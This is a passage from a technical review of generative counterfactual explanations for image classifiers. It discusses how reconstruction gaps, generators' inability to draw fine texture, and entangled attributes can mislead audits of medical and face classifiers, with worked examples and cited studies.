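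The study also found that people who saw LIME explanations trusted the system about as much as people who saw GANterfactual explanations, even though the LIME group was much worse at predicting its answers. Mertes and colleagues suspect that this trust was unjustified.

### Leaving the classifier out on purpose

Some researchers regard the classifier's absence as an advantage. Zia, Nisar and Murtaza (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*, object that explanations based on a classifier reveal only the features that are enough to change its answer. A doctor who wants to see the full extent of a disease needs more than that. Their CycleGAN-based method learns a map M that turns a diseased image into its healthy counterpart when added to it:

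$$x^-=x^++M(x^+)$$

Ideally, the map contains every visible effect of the disease, whether or not any classifier uses it.

He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, go further and present a method without a classifier as a general way to make counterfactual explanations. They argue that edits guided by a classifier inherit the classifier's faults, such as reliance on shortcuts. Their method uses StyleGAN2 instead of CycleGAN. In the main experiment, the two groups were brain scans with and without a tumour.

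1. An encoder finds a latent code w for each scan.
2. A second network splits w into a common part c, meant to describe the anatomy that both groups share, and a class-specific part s, meant to describe the tumour. The two parts add up to w.
3. To add a tumour to a healthy scan, the method combines the healthy scan's c with the s of a scan that has a tumour, and the generator draws the result. To remove a tumour, it keeps c and drops s.
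4. A refinement step adjusts the generator's intermediate features to bring back fine detail.

Requiring c and s to add up to w does not ensure that the tumour is encoded in s. He and Gori therefore train a discriminator to predict from c alone whether the scan contains a tumour, and another network to predict s from c. The splitting network learns to make both predictions fail.

The edits were tested with a separate classifier trained on real scans. With only the reconstruction losses, 53.5% of the edited scans were assigned to the intended class. Adding the discriminator raised this to 63.8%, and adding the second network raised it to 93.9%. The refinement step made the edited scans more realistic but lowered the figure to 91.4%.

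He and Gori also compared their method with diffusion methods, including three that use a classifier to guide the edit: ACE, DiME and FastDiME. Weng and colleagues used FastDiME to remove pacemakers.

| Method | Uses the classifier | Flip rate, adding tumours | Flip rate, removing tumours | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Yes | 97.7% | 89.5% | 21 |
| DiME | Yes | 94.7% | 74.1% | 294 |
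| FastDiME | Yes | 90.5% | 69.6% | 16 |
| He and Gori | No | 95.3% | 91.4% | 0.25 |

A method that doesn't use the classifier flips its decisions about as often as the best of the three methods that do, and more often than the other two. This makes sense because if an edit convincingly adds a tumour, any competent tumour classifier should change its answer, whichever features of the tumour it uses.

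For the same reason, we can learn little about the classifier from the flips. Suppose one classifier responds to the brightness of the tumour and another to the way it pushes the surrounding tissue aside. He and Gori's method would produce the same picture for both, and it would flip both predictions. The picture is a good illustration of what a tumour looks like in this patient's brain, but it can't show how the two classifiers differ.

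He and Gori describe their method as "less sensitive to classifier biases". This is useful for showing a doctor what the disease looks like, but a drawback for auditing a classifier, because the auditor needs to see those biases. For example, if a classifier depended on a hospital tag, a generator trained on scans without tags would never show that dependence. He and Gori acknowledge that their method cannot establish causes, and say the same of other recent counterfactual methods.

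Edits that fail to flip the classifier's decision can be more informative than edits that succeed. When He and Gori's method removed tumours, the decision did not flip for 8.6% of the scans. If some of those scans have no trace of a tumour left, the classifier must be responding to something else in the picture, and those scans would be a good place to look for a shortcut.

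## Which of a classifier's cues can the generator not show?

A latent-space method can only show changes that its generator can draw. If a classifier relies on a cue that the generator leaves out or always draws the same way, the counterfactual images can't reveal this. They can still flip the decision by changing other cues, so a viewer can't tell from the images that a cue is missing. Comparing the classifier's scores for the original image and its reconstruction often exposes the problem, but a cue can stay hidden even when the two scores match.

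### The gradient passes through the generator

Latent Shift and similar methods follow the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the latent code. With f for the classifier and G for the generator, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_z f(G(z)) = J_G(z)^\top\,\nabla_x f(G(z))$$

The last factor is the pixel gradient, the rate at which the classifier's output rises as each pixel gets brighter. J is the generator's Jacobian, a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each number in the latent code. Each entry is the rate at which its row's pixel changes as its column's number increases.

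The pixel gradient reflects all the pixel changes the classifier responds to near the current image. Multiplying it by the transposed Jacobian Jᵀ keeps only the part that the generator can produce through small changes to the code. Let u be a pattern of pixel changes, such as a slightly coarser texture, and suppose that no small change to the code moves the image even partly in that direction. Then u is perpendicular to every column of J, so Jᵀu = 0, and u adds nothing to the latent gradient however strongly the classifier responds to it.

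Latent Shift's latent code has 4,608 numbers, while the classifier's input has 50,176 pixels. At any point in the latent space, there are therefore at least 45,568 independent patterns of pixel change that the decoder cannot produce. Most of these are probably noise, and Cohen and colleagues rely on the fixed decoder to keep spurious pixels from changing. But the decoder has no means of separating noise from cues that the classifier learned, so it can exclude both. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a decoder that is not expressive enough will misrepresent the classifier's features.

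The generator also limits the edit when it draws the new code. For a small step λ, the image changes by approximately

$$\lambda\,J J^\top\,\nabla_x f$$

so a cue that the generator varies only weakly shrinks twice. If the generator changes texture at a tenth of the rate at which it changes heart width, and the classifier gives the two equal weight, the picture will show a hundredth as much change in texture.

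AttFind tries out style values instead of following a gradient, but it can't add a cue that no image in the generator's range contains.

### A classifier with three cues

Suppose that a classifier for heart disease computes its logit from three features:

$$f = 3\times\text{heart width} + 1\times\text{opacity} + 4\times\text{fine texture}$$

The classifier predicts disease when its logit is above 0. Each feature is measured relative to its average, so a negative heart width means a narrower heart than average. The generator has one latent number for heart width and one for opacity, and it always sets texture to 0.

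The pixel gradient, written in terms of heart width, opacity and texture, is (3, 1, 4). The Jacobian has no entry for texture, so the latent gradient is (3, 1). A step of −0.08 along it lowers heart width by 0.24 and opacity by 0.08.

| Image | Heart width | Opacity | Texture | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-ray | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Reconstruction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Edited reconstruction | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.1 |
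| Real X-ray with the same edit | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The edit flips the prediction for the reconstruction, and a viewer would see a narrower heart and slightly clearer lungs. Both features affect the classifier, so the explanation isn't false. But texture supplied 2.0 of the original 2.7, and the same edit on the real X-ray leaves the prediction firmly positive. Bringing the real X-ray to the cut-off without changing its texture would take a step of −0.27, almost four times the −0.07 that the reconstruction needs.

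The reconstruction gap here is 2.0, two and a half times the effect of the edit. A reader can tell by comparing the first two rows that something is missing, but not that it is texture.

### How far do predictions move before any edit?

Cohen and colleagues measured this gap for Latent Shift in an appendix. For each classifier and finding, they took 500 X-rays with the finding and 500 without it, passed them through the autoencoder unedited, and scored them again. On average, reconstruction lowered the prediction by 0.12 for the positive X-rays and by 0.04 for the negative ones. They conclude that the autoencoder seems to remove some of the features that cause high predictions.

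The table gives the average prediction before and after reconstruction for some of the classifiers and findings. The last column is the positive average minus the negative average.

| Classifier and finding | Positive X-rays | Negative X-rays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| JF Healthcare, atelectasis | 0.47 → 0.36 | 0.30 → 0.34 | 0.17 → 0.02 |
| JF Healthcare, cardiomegaly | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.29 → 0.36 | 0.41 → 0.14 |
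| JF Healthcare, effusion | 0.54 → 0.32 | 0.18 → 0.22 | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| XRV-mimic_ch, lung opacity | 0.59 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.24 | 0.21 → 0.15 |
| XRV-all, effusion | 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.33 → 0.26 |
| XRV-all, pneumothorax | 0.49 → 0.43 | 0.34 → 0.28 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

For lung opacity in XRV-mimic_ch, reconstruction alone lowered the average positive prediction by about a third, from above the classifiers' cut-off of 0.5 to well below it. That drop is as large as the one Latent Shift's edit is meant to produce.

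Predictions for the negative X-rays also fell, by 0.14, so not all of this drop came from losing signs of disease. Most of it may reflect something common to all reconstructions, such as smoother images. The difference column is more informative. XRV-all's pneumothorax predictions fell by the same amount for positive and negative X-rays, so the difference between them remained. For JF Healthcare's classifier, predictions fell for positive X-rays and rose for negative ones, and the difference for atelectasis almost vanished. The autoencoder evidently lost much of what this classifier used to tell the two groups apart.

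Comparing classifiers through a shared autoencoder is therefore less fair than it seems. For effusion, the autoencoder removed 0.26 of the difference in JF Healthcare's classifier but only 0.07 in XRV-all, so it hides more of what the first classifier uses.

The appendix gives only averages. If reconstruction raised some predictions and lowered others, the typical gap for a single X-ray could be larger than these figures suggest.

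### Objects that GANs leave out

The autoencoder was losing features that nobody had identified. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tried to identify what is missing from a GAN's images. They used a segmentation network to label each pixel in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images as one of 336 kinds of object, then compared the area that each kind covered in the two sets.

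A GAN trained on photographs of churches generated images in which people, cars and fences took up too little space. Rarity does not explain this, because people were more common in the training photographs than some objects the GAN did generate, such as fountains.

Bau and colleagues summarised the differences as a single distance between the averages and covariances of these areas, with 0 for a perfect match. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57, so StyleGAN was fairly close, but its images still contained too few doors, wardrobes and people.

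Bau and colleagues then looked at single photographs. If a reconstruction leaves out a person, the generator may be unable to draw one, or the encoder may have found a poor code. To tell which, they split the generator into its early layers and its later layers, G_f. Any image the whole generator can make is also an output of G_f for some input, so if G_f cannot make an image, neither can the whole generator. Searching for an input to G_f is also much easier than searching for a latent code. On generated images, for which an exact match exists, this search recovered the picture almost exactly, so when it failed on a real photograph, the generator was the likely cause.

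When the generator failed to draw an object, such as a person or a fence, it filled in the scene as if the object had never been there, rather than drawing a distorted or blurred version. Sometimes it substituted something more familiar. For example, a bedroom generator redrew a dining table with a white tablecloth to resemble a bed with a white sheet.

Clean omissions are a problem for explanation because the reconstruction still looks like a realistic photograph. If a scene classifier relied on the people outside a church and the generator left them out, a viewer who saw only the reconstruction and the counterfactual would have no reason to suspect that the people mattered. The display should therefore include the original photograph.

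### Fine detail

Texture is harder to check by eye. Researchers often study it by splitting an image into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, while high frequencies carry sharp edges and fine texture. According to *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021), the mismatch between real and GAN-generated images grows with frequency.

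Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, tested the two halves of a GAN separately to find the cause. They first trained generators to reproduce ten images from ten codes, with direct feedback on every pixel. Generators that enlarged their small internal grids into a full image by averaging between neighbouring values produced too little fine detail. Those that inserted zeros between values produced too much, in a checkerboard pattern, although later layers could correct this if the loss penalised it strongly enough.

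They then tested the discriminator on its own. It could detect high frequencies when they were strong but was poor at detecting faint signals of any frequency. High frequencies are faint in natural photographs, so the discriminator gives the generator little training signal to reproduce them correctly. *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) attributes more of the problem to the generator, arguing that the mathematics of convolution filters restricts high frequencies more than low ones.

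StyleGAN2, the basis of StylEx, was affected too. Schwarz and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish real images from StyleGAN2's using only a curve fitted to the top quarter of each image's frequencies. Its accuracy was 92% for cats, 92% for dogs and 99% for faces, where chance would be 50%. Fine-tuning StyleGAN2 with a second discriminator that used the frequencies lowered the accuracy for dogs to 66%, but worsened the Fréchet Inception Distance from 7.4 to 12.1. For faces, accuracy fell only to 94%.

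The three-cue example simplifies by setting texture to 0, whereas StyleGAN2's error was an excess at the highest frequencies. A generator that always added the same excess texture would hide the cue equally well, because a constant has no gradient, but the score would rise on reconstruction instead of falling.

These experiments measured the total amount of fine detail, not whether a generator can vary a particular texture from one image to the next. Given their results, classifiers that rely on fine texture will probably be hard to explain with a GAN, but the reconstruction gap has to be measured for each classifier and generator.

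### Have newer generators solved the problem?

Diffusion models produce sharper and more varied images than the GANs of 2019, but fine detail is still their weak point. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) found that as an image forms, its broad structure settles early, while high-frequency detail is complete only at the very end. *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that diffusion images are usually smoother than real ones and that the mismatch grows towards high frequencies, as it does for GANs. The training loss may be part of the cause. In *Spectral Regularization for Diffusion Models*, Chandran, Roque dos Santos and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual loss does not account for frequency. Adding terms that do improved their samples, most of all at higher resolutions.

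Many diffusion models also work inside the latent space of an autoencoder to save computation. Every finished image has to pass through the autoencoder's decoder, so the autoencoder limits what the images can show, as *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025) notes for brain scans.

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) measured that ceiling for everyday photographs. They passed a training set of 200 ImageNet classes through the autoencoders of three image generators, trained classifiers on the reconstructions, and tested them on unaltered photographs. They repeated this with images filtered to keep only low or only high frequencies.

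| Training images | Accuracy, full images | Accuracy, low frequencies only | Accuracy, high frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 73.0% | 64.5% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 70.5% | 63.1% | 37.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 69.7% | 62.8% | 37.1% |
| Flux (2024) | 70.6% | 63.4% | 37.7% |

Accuracy on full images barely drops, because a classifier can still use shape and colour. When only fine detail is available, accuracy drops by about 14 points, and the 2024 autoencoder does no better than the 2022 one.

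Medical results look more reassuring at first. In *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026) compared classifiers trained on original scans with classifiers trained on reconstructions from five autoencoders, including the one from the newer Flux.2. They found no significant difference overall across four datasets, but the choice of autoencoder mattered in some cases. On chest X-rays, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) was 0.263 with originals, 0.247 with Flux.2 and 0.205 with MedVAE, an autoencoder made for medical images. *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* (2025) also found only a small loss for microscope images, and fine-tuning the autoencoder on such images reduced the loss further.

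However, Dombrowski and colleagues trained a new classifier on each set of reconstructions. A new classifier can learn whichever cues survive reconstruction, but the classifier being explained is fixed and may rely on cues that were lost. Their results show that modern autoencoders keep enough information to make a diagnosis, but not that they keep the information a given classifier uses.

### Reporting the gap and restoring lost detail

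The easiest remedy is to report the classifier's output on the original, the reconstruction and the counterfactual for every image, which takes one extra run of the classifier. Logits are better than probabilities here because a fall in the logit from 8 to 6, as large as the gap in the three-cue example, only moves the probability from 99.97% to 99.75%.

Discarding images with a large gap makes each remaining explanation more trustworthy but distorts any summary of them. If a classifier uses heart width for some patients and texture for others, this removes the texture cases, and heart width will appear to be the classifier's only cue.

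A second remedy adds back whatever the reconstruction lost. With x for the original, x̂ for the reconstruction and x′ for the counterfactual, the corrected image is

$$x'' = x' + (x-\hat x)$$

In the three-cue example, this is the last row of the table, with a logit of 1.9. The correction exposes the false flip, but it can't show that texture was responsible, because the edit doesn't change the texture.

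Adding the residual directly also fails when an edit moves something. If the heart shrinks, the fine detail of its old border remains as a ghostly outline. *High-Fidelity GAN Inversion for Image Attribute Editing* (2021) therefore trains a network to align the lost detail with the edited picture before merging the two, and *StyleRes* (2022) learns features for the missing detail that adapt to the edit. Both methods improve the pictures, but the classifier's input then also depends on another trained network.

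Other methods copy the original pixels back wherever the edit shouldn't apply. ACE, the diffusion method from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), makes a mask from the areas that changed most and keeps the original everywhere else. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, do something similar with a learned mask. In regions meant to stay the same, copying reduced the average error from 0.0190 to 0.0075 on a scale from 0 to 1. They caution that copying does not guarantee the mask covers the right region. The pixels inside the mask still come from the generator, so an edit to the heart would lose a texture cue there.

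### Richer codes

A longer or more flexible code can reproduce more of the image. StyleGAN users often replace the single code in W with a separate one for each layer, an extended space called W+. *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) notes that W+ codes reconstruct best but give worse edits. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) found the same trade-off after enlarging W, and again after optimising the generator's noise inputs along with the code. Latent Shift's bottleneck experiments showed a similar trade-off, with long codes producing scattered spots instead of a change in the heart.

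Pivotal tuning avoids much of this trade-off by keeping the code in W and adjusting the generator's weights to fit the one photograph. But a perfect reconstruction is not enough for an explanation. Suppose someone retunes the generator in the three-cue example so that it always draws texture as 0.5. The reconstruction now scores 2.7, the same as the real X-ray, so the gap is zero. The latent gradient is still (3, 1), because the generator draws the texture correctly but can't vary it. The search will still narrow the heart until the prediction flips, without showing the viewer that texture matters.

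Recent diffusion methods can have the same limitation. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) explains that a diffusion autoencoder splits an image into a short code for its overall content and a second, noise-like code for fine detail. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) edit only the first code, which comes from a large pretrained image model such as CLIP. The second holds whatever the first does not determine, such as pose, layout and texture. They store the noise from every diffusion step, so they can reproduce the original image exactly and the reconstruction gap is zero by design. If the classifier depends on a texture that CLIP's code leaves out, that texture is in the stored noise, which the edit does not directly change.

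They also choose the direction of the edit with a linear model, fitted to predict the classifier's output from the pretrained code, so a cue missing from that code can't influence the direction either. They recommend separately checking how well the linear model predicts the classifier's output, which would help reveal such a cue, though the reconstruction gap would not.

A code may also contain a cue in a form that is hard to use. When Dombrowski and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the latent codes of skin images, balanced accuracy was at least 18 points lower than with the pictures the decoder reconstructed from the same codes. They suspect that autoencoders scatter the relevant features across fine spatial patterns in the code. If so, a simple latent direction may fail to change a cue that the code contains.

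### Training the generator with the classifier

Classifier-specific training addresses the problem most directly because it penalises the reconstruction gap while the generator is learning. In *Explaining in Style*, a generator trained this way produced the diseased retinas that an ordinary GAN had left out. But the method requires training a new generator for every classifier, which *LeapFactual* (2025) calls costly and complex.

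Even then, a generator can close the gap without restoring the missing cue. In the three-cue example, it could recover the missing 2.0 by learning to draw texture, or by drawing the heart 0.67 wider, since 3 × 0.67 is about 2.0. Widening the heart would exaggerate a cue that the generator can already draw. The reconstruction losses discourage this, but only weakly when the feature is small or faint. Detecting it requires comparing the original and reconstructed images as well as their scores, for instance by measuring the heart in both.

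## When one direction changes several things, which of them moved the classifier?

A generator can draw a cue correctly and still mislead viewers if it can't change that cue without changing something else. If the hearts in its images always grow as the lung texture gets coarser, nobody can tell from those images which change raised the classifier's score. Viewers will usually credit the one that is easier to see.

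This is ordinary confounding, and the usual remedies help. Researchers can record which attributes changed in each picture and look for pictures in which some changed without the others. But this works only for attributes that somebody thought to record.

### Crediting the wrong cue

Take again the classifier whose logit is 3 times heart width, plus opacity, plus 4 times fine texture. This time the generator can vary texture, but it always draws texture at half the heart width. The slope of the logit along a latent number z adds up the effects of every feature that z changes:

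$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}=\sum_j w_j\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial z}$$

Here w is the classifier's weight on feature a. The weights are 3 for heart width and 4 for texture. Raising the latent number for heart width by 1 widens the heart by 1 but also raises texture by 0.5, so the slope is 3 + 4 × 0.5 = 5 rather than 3.

If the classifier instead gives heart width a weight of 0, the slope is still 2, all of it from texture. The explanation shows the heart growing as the score rises, and a viewer who doesn't notice the slightly coarser lungs will conclude that the classifier uses heart width. A tie in the opposite direction can hide a cue that the classifier does use. If texture fell by 0.75 whenever the heart widened by 1, the original classifier's slope would be 3 − 3 = 0, and heart width would seem not to matter.

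A better search can't identify which change moved the classifier. The three classifiers below weight opacity equally and give identical logits on every image this generator can produce. The real X-ray from the earlier example has a heart width of 0.2, an opacity of 0.1 and a texture of 0.5. Its reconstruction has the same heart width and opacity, but a texture of 0.1.

| Weight on heart width | Weight on texture | Latent slope for heart width | Logit, real X-ray | Logit, reconstruction |
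|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5.1 | 1.1 |

The reconstruction gap distinguishes the three classifiers only because of this patient's texture. On an X-ray with a texture of 0.1, all three gaps would be zero.

### Where the ties come from

Most ties between attributes come from correlations in the generator's training images, such as the one between pacemakers and enlarged hearts. Newer generators have them too. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that when ACE, the diffusion method with a mask, edited faces from "young" to "old", it put dark patches on some women's chins. The paper attributes the patches to a correlation between beards and age among the men in CelebA, and treats them as an artefact. But the age classifier guides ACE's edits, so if beards raise its "old" score,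 the patches are a crude but accurate explanation of how it classifies faces.

A generator can also fail to produce an unusual combination of features. The diffusion method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* leaves women's faces almost unchanged when used to add a beard, because bearded women are rare in CelebA. The paper presents this as a strength, since the pictures stay plausible. It is a drawback for someone auditing a classifier, because an almost unchanged face can't be used to test how the classifier would treat a bearded woman.

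Some side changes come from how a diffusion model is guided rather than from the data. Many diffusion models take a list of attributes as input, and a guidance weight exaggerates the difference between the model's output with the list and without it. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* that a single weight strengthens the whole list. If a user changes only "female" to "male" and leaves "young" and "smiling" alone, the person may also come out younger and smiling more broadly. The paper uses separate weights for the attributes that should change and those that should not. This reduces the side effects, but someone has to name and group the attributes in advance.

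### Make-up, hair and a smile classifier

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, ran into entanglement when they tested a smile classifier for bias. They trained a GAN on CelebA and an encoder to find latent codes for real photographs. For each attribute, such as heavy make-up, they found an editing direction d much as InterFaceGAN does, from 800 codes of photographs with the attribute and 800 without it. They kept smiling and gender equally common in both groups, so that the direction would not pick up either. Their main measure is the average change in the smile score f when the code moves along d:

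$$S=\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z+d))-f(G(z))\big]$$

The score changed roughly in proportion to the distance moved, and more strongly for faces that started near the decision boundary. Some predictions flipped even though the mouth looked the same.

According to Denton and colleagues, S may be large because the classifier responds to the attribute, or because the edit changes something else that the classifier responds to. The make-up direction often changed the style or colour of the hair, and it sometimes changed the hair's length or added or removed a beard. Balancing the photographs by gender had not separated these features inside the GAN.

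On real photographs, the classifier wrongly predicted a smile for 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up and 12.3% of those without. It also missed fewer smiles when the person wore make-up (4.1% against 9.8%). This bias towards "smiling" for faces with make-up agrees with the evidence from the GAN. But make-up is correlated with gender and hairstyle in both the photographs and the GAN, so neither kind of evidence can show that make-up itself moved the classifier.

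Denton and colleagues proposed asking people which attributes they saw change, and left that study to future work.

### Half a million annotations

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) investigated which attributes cause gender classifiers to make mistakes.

1. They generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and had people rate attributes such as skin colour, hair length and age. They avoided labelling the faces with a classifier, because its biases would have leaked into the directions.
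2. They fitted a latent direction to each attribute and adjusted it to run parallel to the boundaries for the others, so that moving along it would not cross them. Before this correction, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.
3. They built 1,000 sets of eight faces. Within a set, the faces covered every combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance.
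4. People rated all 8,000 faces, and the analysis used their ratings instead of the intended attributes. In one set, a face meant to be female looked male to the raters.
5. After removing faces that looked fake, ambiguous or younger than adult, they had 5,335 left to test two gender classifiers.

The study needed about 520,000 annotations, which took ten hours and, at 1.2 cents each, cost roughly $6,000.

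For comparison, they tested both classifiers on a replica of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a collection of portraits of African and Scandinavian members of parliament. Both made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group, as three commercial systems had done before. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, but gender, hair length, age, facial hair and make-up all affected them.

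Balakrishnan and colleagues think hair length explains much of the disagreement. The classifiers made more mistakes on women with short hair, and very few light-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits have short hair. A weakness with short-haired women would therefore look like a weakness with dark-skinned women. The remedy would then be to train the classifiers on more photographs of short-haired women of every skin colour.

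That is a plausible account of these two classifiers, but the researchers did not run the commercial systems on the generated faces. They also found ties that the correction had missed. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which is probably why long hair didn't seem to cause errors on men. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which nobody had annotated. If the classifiers used earrings to identify women, they would do unusually well on the dark-skinned women. This could hide a real effect of skin colour and so produce the study's most surprising result.

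The same approach works for other face tasks. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) applied it to systems that judge whether two pictures show the same person, using 48,000 pairs of generated images and 555,000 annotations. Medical images are harder because the raters have to be specialists. In *Real world relevance of generative counterfactual explanations*, one radiologist reviewed the latent factors that flipped a pneumonia classifier and judged some clinically informative and others possibly spurious. A radiologist can identify suspicious factors this way, but can't determine which change moved the score when one factor changes several things.

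### What a causal reading requires

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the quantity these studies are after. For a concept C that is present (1) or absent (0) in an image I,

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

The "do" means setting the concept while leaving every other concept as it was. Without it, the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't.

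They tested estimates of this effect on drawings of a single bar. The classifier labelled each bar as horizontal or vertical, and they varied how strongly the bar's colour correlated with its orientation in the training data. Because they drew the bars themselves, they could recolour each one and measure the true effect of colour exactly. They then estimated that effect with a VAE that took the colour and orientation as inputs.

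| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect of colour | Plain comparison of red and green bars | VAE, both images generated | VAE, original against edited image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The plain comparison overstates the effect every time. Pairs of generated images give estimates close to the true effect. Editing an existing image is much less accurate, perhaps because this version compares the original with the counterfactual, so the measured difference includes reconstruction error.

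The bars are an easy case because the VAE received both attributes that mattered as separate inputs. Goyal and colleagues warn that their generator can itself be confounded and might add cars when asked for bicycles. As a check, they added a meaningless random feature to images of digits and confirmed that its estimated effect was almost zero (0.003). A random feature isn't correlated with anything, so this check can expose a badly broken estimate but can't detect entanglement.

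The causal reading of AttFind's averages in *Explaining in Style* is sound for the style coordinate itself. For the attribute that a person names after looking at the pictures, several conditions have to hold:

- The coordinate changes only that attribute, or the classifier doesn't respond to anything else it changes.
- The size of the step is stated, and the generator still draws plausible images after a step that large.
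- The classifier treats reconstructions much as it treats the original photographs.
- The average covers all the images in question, whereas AttFind's later averages cover only the images it has not yet removed.
- Somebody measures the effect again on new images. The largest of several thousand noisy averages tends to be too large.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. When it fails, regression can sometimes separate the effects, provided the attributes don't always change in the same proportion. Suppose two edits both widen the heart by 1, but one raises texture by 0.5 and the logit by 5.0, while the other raises texture by 0.2 and the logit by 3.8. The extra 0.3 of texture accounts for the extra 1.2 in the logit, so texture has a weight of 4 and heart width a weight of 3. If texture always rose by exactly 0.5 when the heart widened by 1, regression could not separate the two weights.

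Balakrishnan and colleagues used this kind of adjustment and listed its assumptions. The regression must have a form that suits the data, include every relevant attribute, and leave out attributes that the one under study influences, because these could absorb part of its effect. They add that an experimenter can never be completely sure of meeting these conditions.

### Showing one classifier's counterfactuals to another

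People are slow and expensive raters, and other classifiers can take over some of the work. In their 2023 study of counterfactual alignment, Cohen and colleagues used Latent Shift to lower one classifier's score, then gave the same pictures to classifiers for other attributes. Write b for the classifier that guided the edit and 1 for another one. With z for the original code and z′ for the edited code, the relative change is

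$$\frac{f_1(D(z'))-f_1(D(z))}{f_b(D(z'))-f_b(D(z))}$$

If the first score falls by 0.6 and the second by 0.3, the relative change is 0.5. A negative value means the scores moved in opposite directions. Cohen and colleagues preferred this ratio to a correlation because a correlation can be high even when the second score barely moves.

One paper applied latent-space counterfactual explanations to 40 face-attribute classifiers and found that lowering the "pointy nose" score also lowered the "arched eyebrows" score. It concludes that classifiers that respond together use the same features.

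That doesn't follow if the generator changes features together. Suppose one classifier's logit is 3 times heart width and another's is 4 times texture, so they share no features. When the generator from the start of this section widens the heart by 1, it also raises texture by 0.5. The first logit rises by 3 and the second by 2, a relative change of 0.67. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a different risk, that a biased generator may fail to change a feature and so hide a shortcut.

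Some of the paper's results suggest that the method measures more than the correlations the generator learned. The labels "male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated in CelebA, yet their classifiers had a low relative change. If the generator reproduced every correlation in its training data, the relative change should have been high.

They also planted a bias by adding 0.3 times the "arched eyebrows" score to the "smiling" score. On the face they show, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. The generator was the same, so the classifier must have caused the difference. This was an easy case, though, because the edit followed the gradient of the same eyebrow classifier that measured the result. Eyebrows had a weight of 0.3 in the smiling score, so they caused about 0.3 × 0.97, or 29%, of its fall, not nearly all of it as 0.97 might suggest.

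Comparing classifiers is safer than interpreting a single value, because the generator's tendency to change attributes together affects all of them. Cohen and colleagues compared classifiers that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, where the training photographs usually showed waterbirds against water. The relative change with a classifier for water backgrounds was 0.35 for an ordinary classifier and 0.25 for one trained to do well on the unusual combinations. On real test images, their AUCs were 0.69 and 0.92 respectively, which confirms that the second classifier relied less on the background. These results don't separate the classifier's contribution to the remaining 0.25 from that of a generator that changes birds and backgrounds together.

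All 40 face classifiers use the same network and differ only in the weights of the last layer. They compute the same internal features, so their outputs can be expected to change together to some extent.

### Is a clean edit always better?

Bender and colleagues try to avoid edits that change several attributes at once. They trained a classifier for blond hair on photographs selected so that gender predicted hair colour 98% of the time. A method that moved straight towards the classifier's decision boundary changed hair colour, gender and make-up together. Their method moves along one component of the latent code at a time. Keeping directions perpendicular, as Li and Xu did, doesn't guarantee that the visible changes are separate, so Bender and colleagues also encode each finished picture again. When ranking components, they count a change in the classifier's decision only if the intended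 component moved in the requested direction.

This check removes many misleading explanations. One test used a classifier trained to separate fireboats from lifeboats on images chosen so that a jet of water revealed the label. A linear approximation of the classifier predicted that 444 edits to the water-jet component would flip the label. Only 109 did when the edited images were generated, and 92 of those passed the check. For another component, which an automatic labeller had named "hertfordshire", the count fell from 309 to 4.

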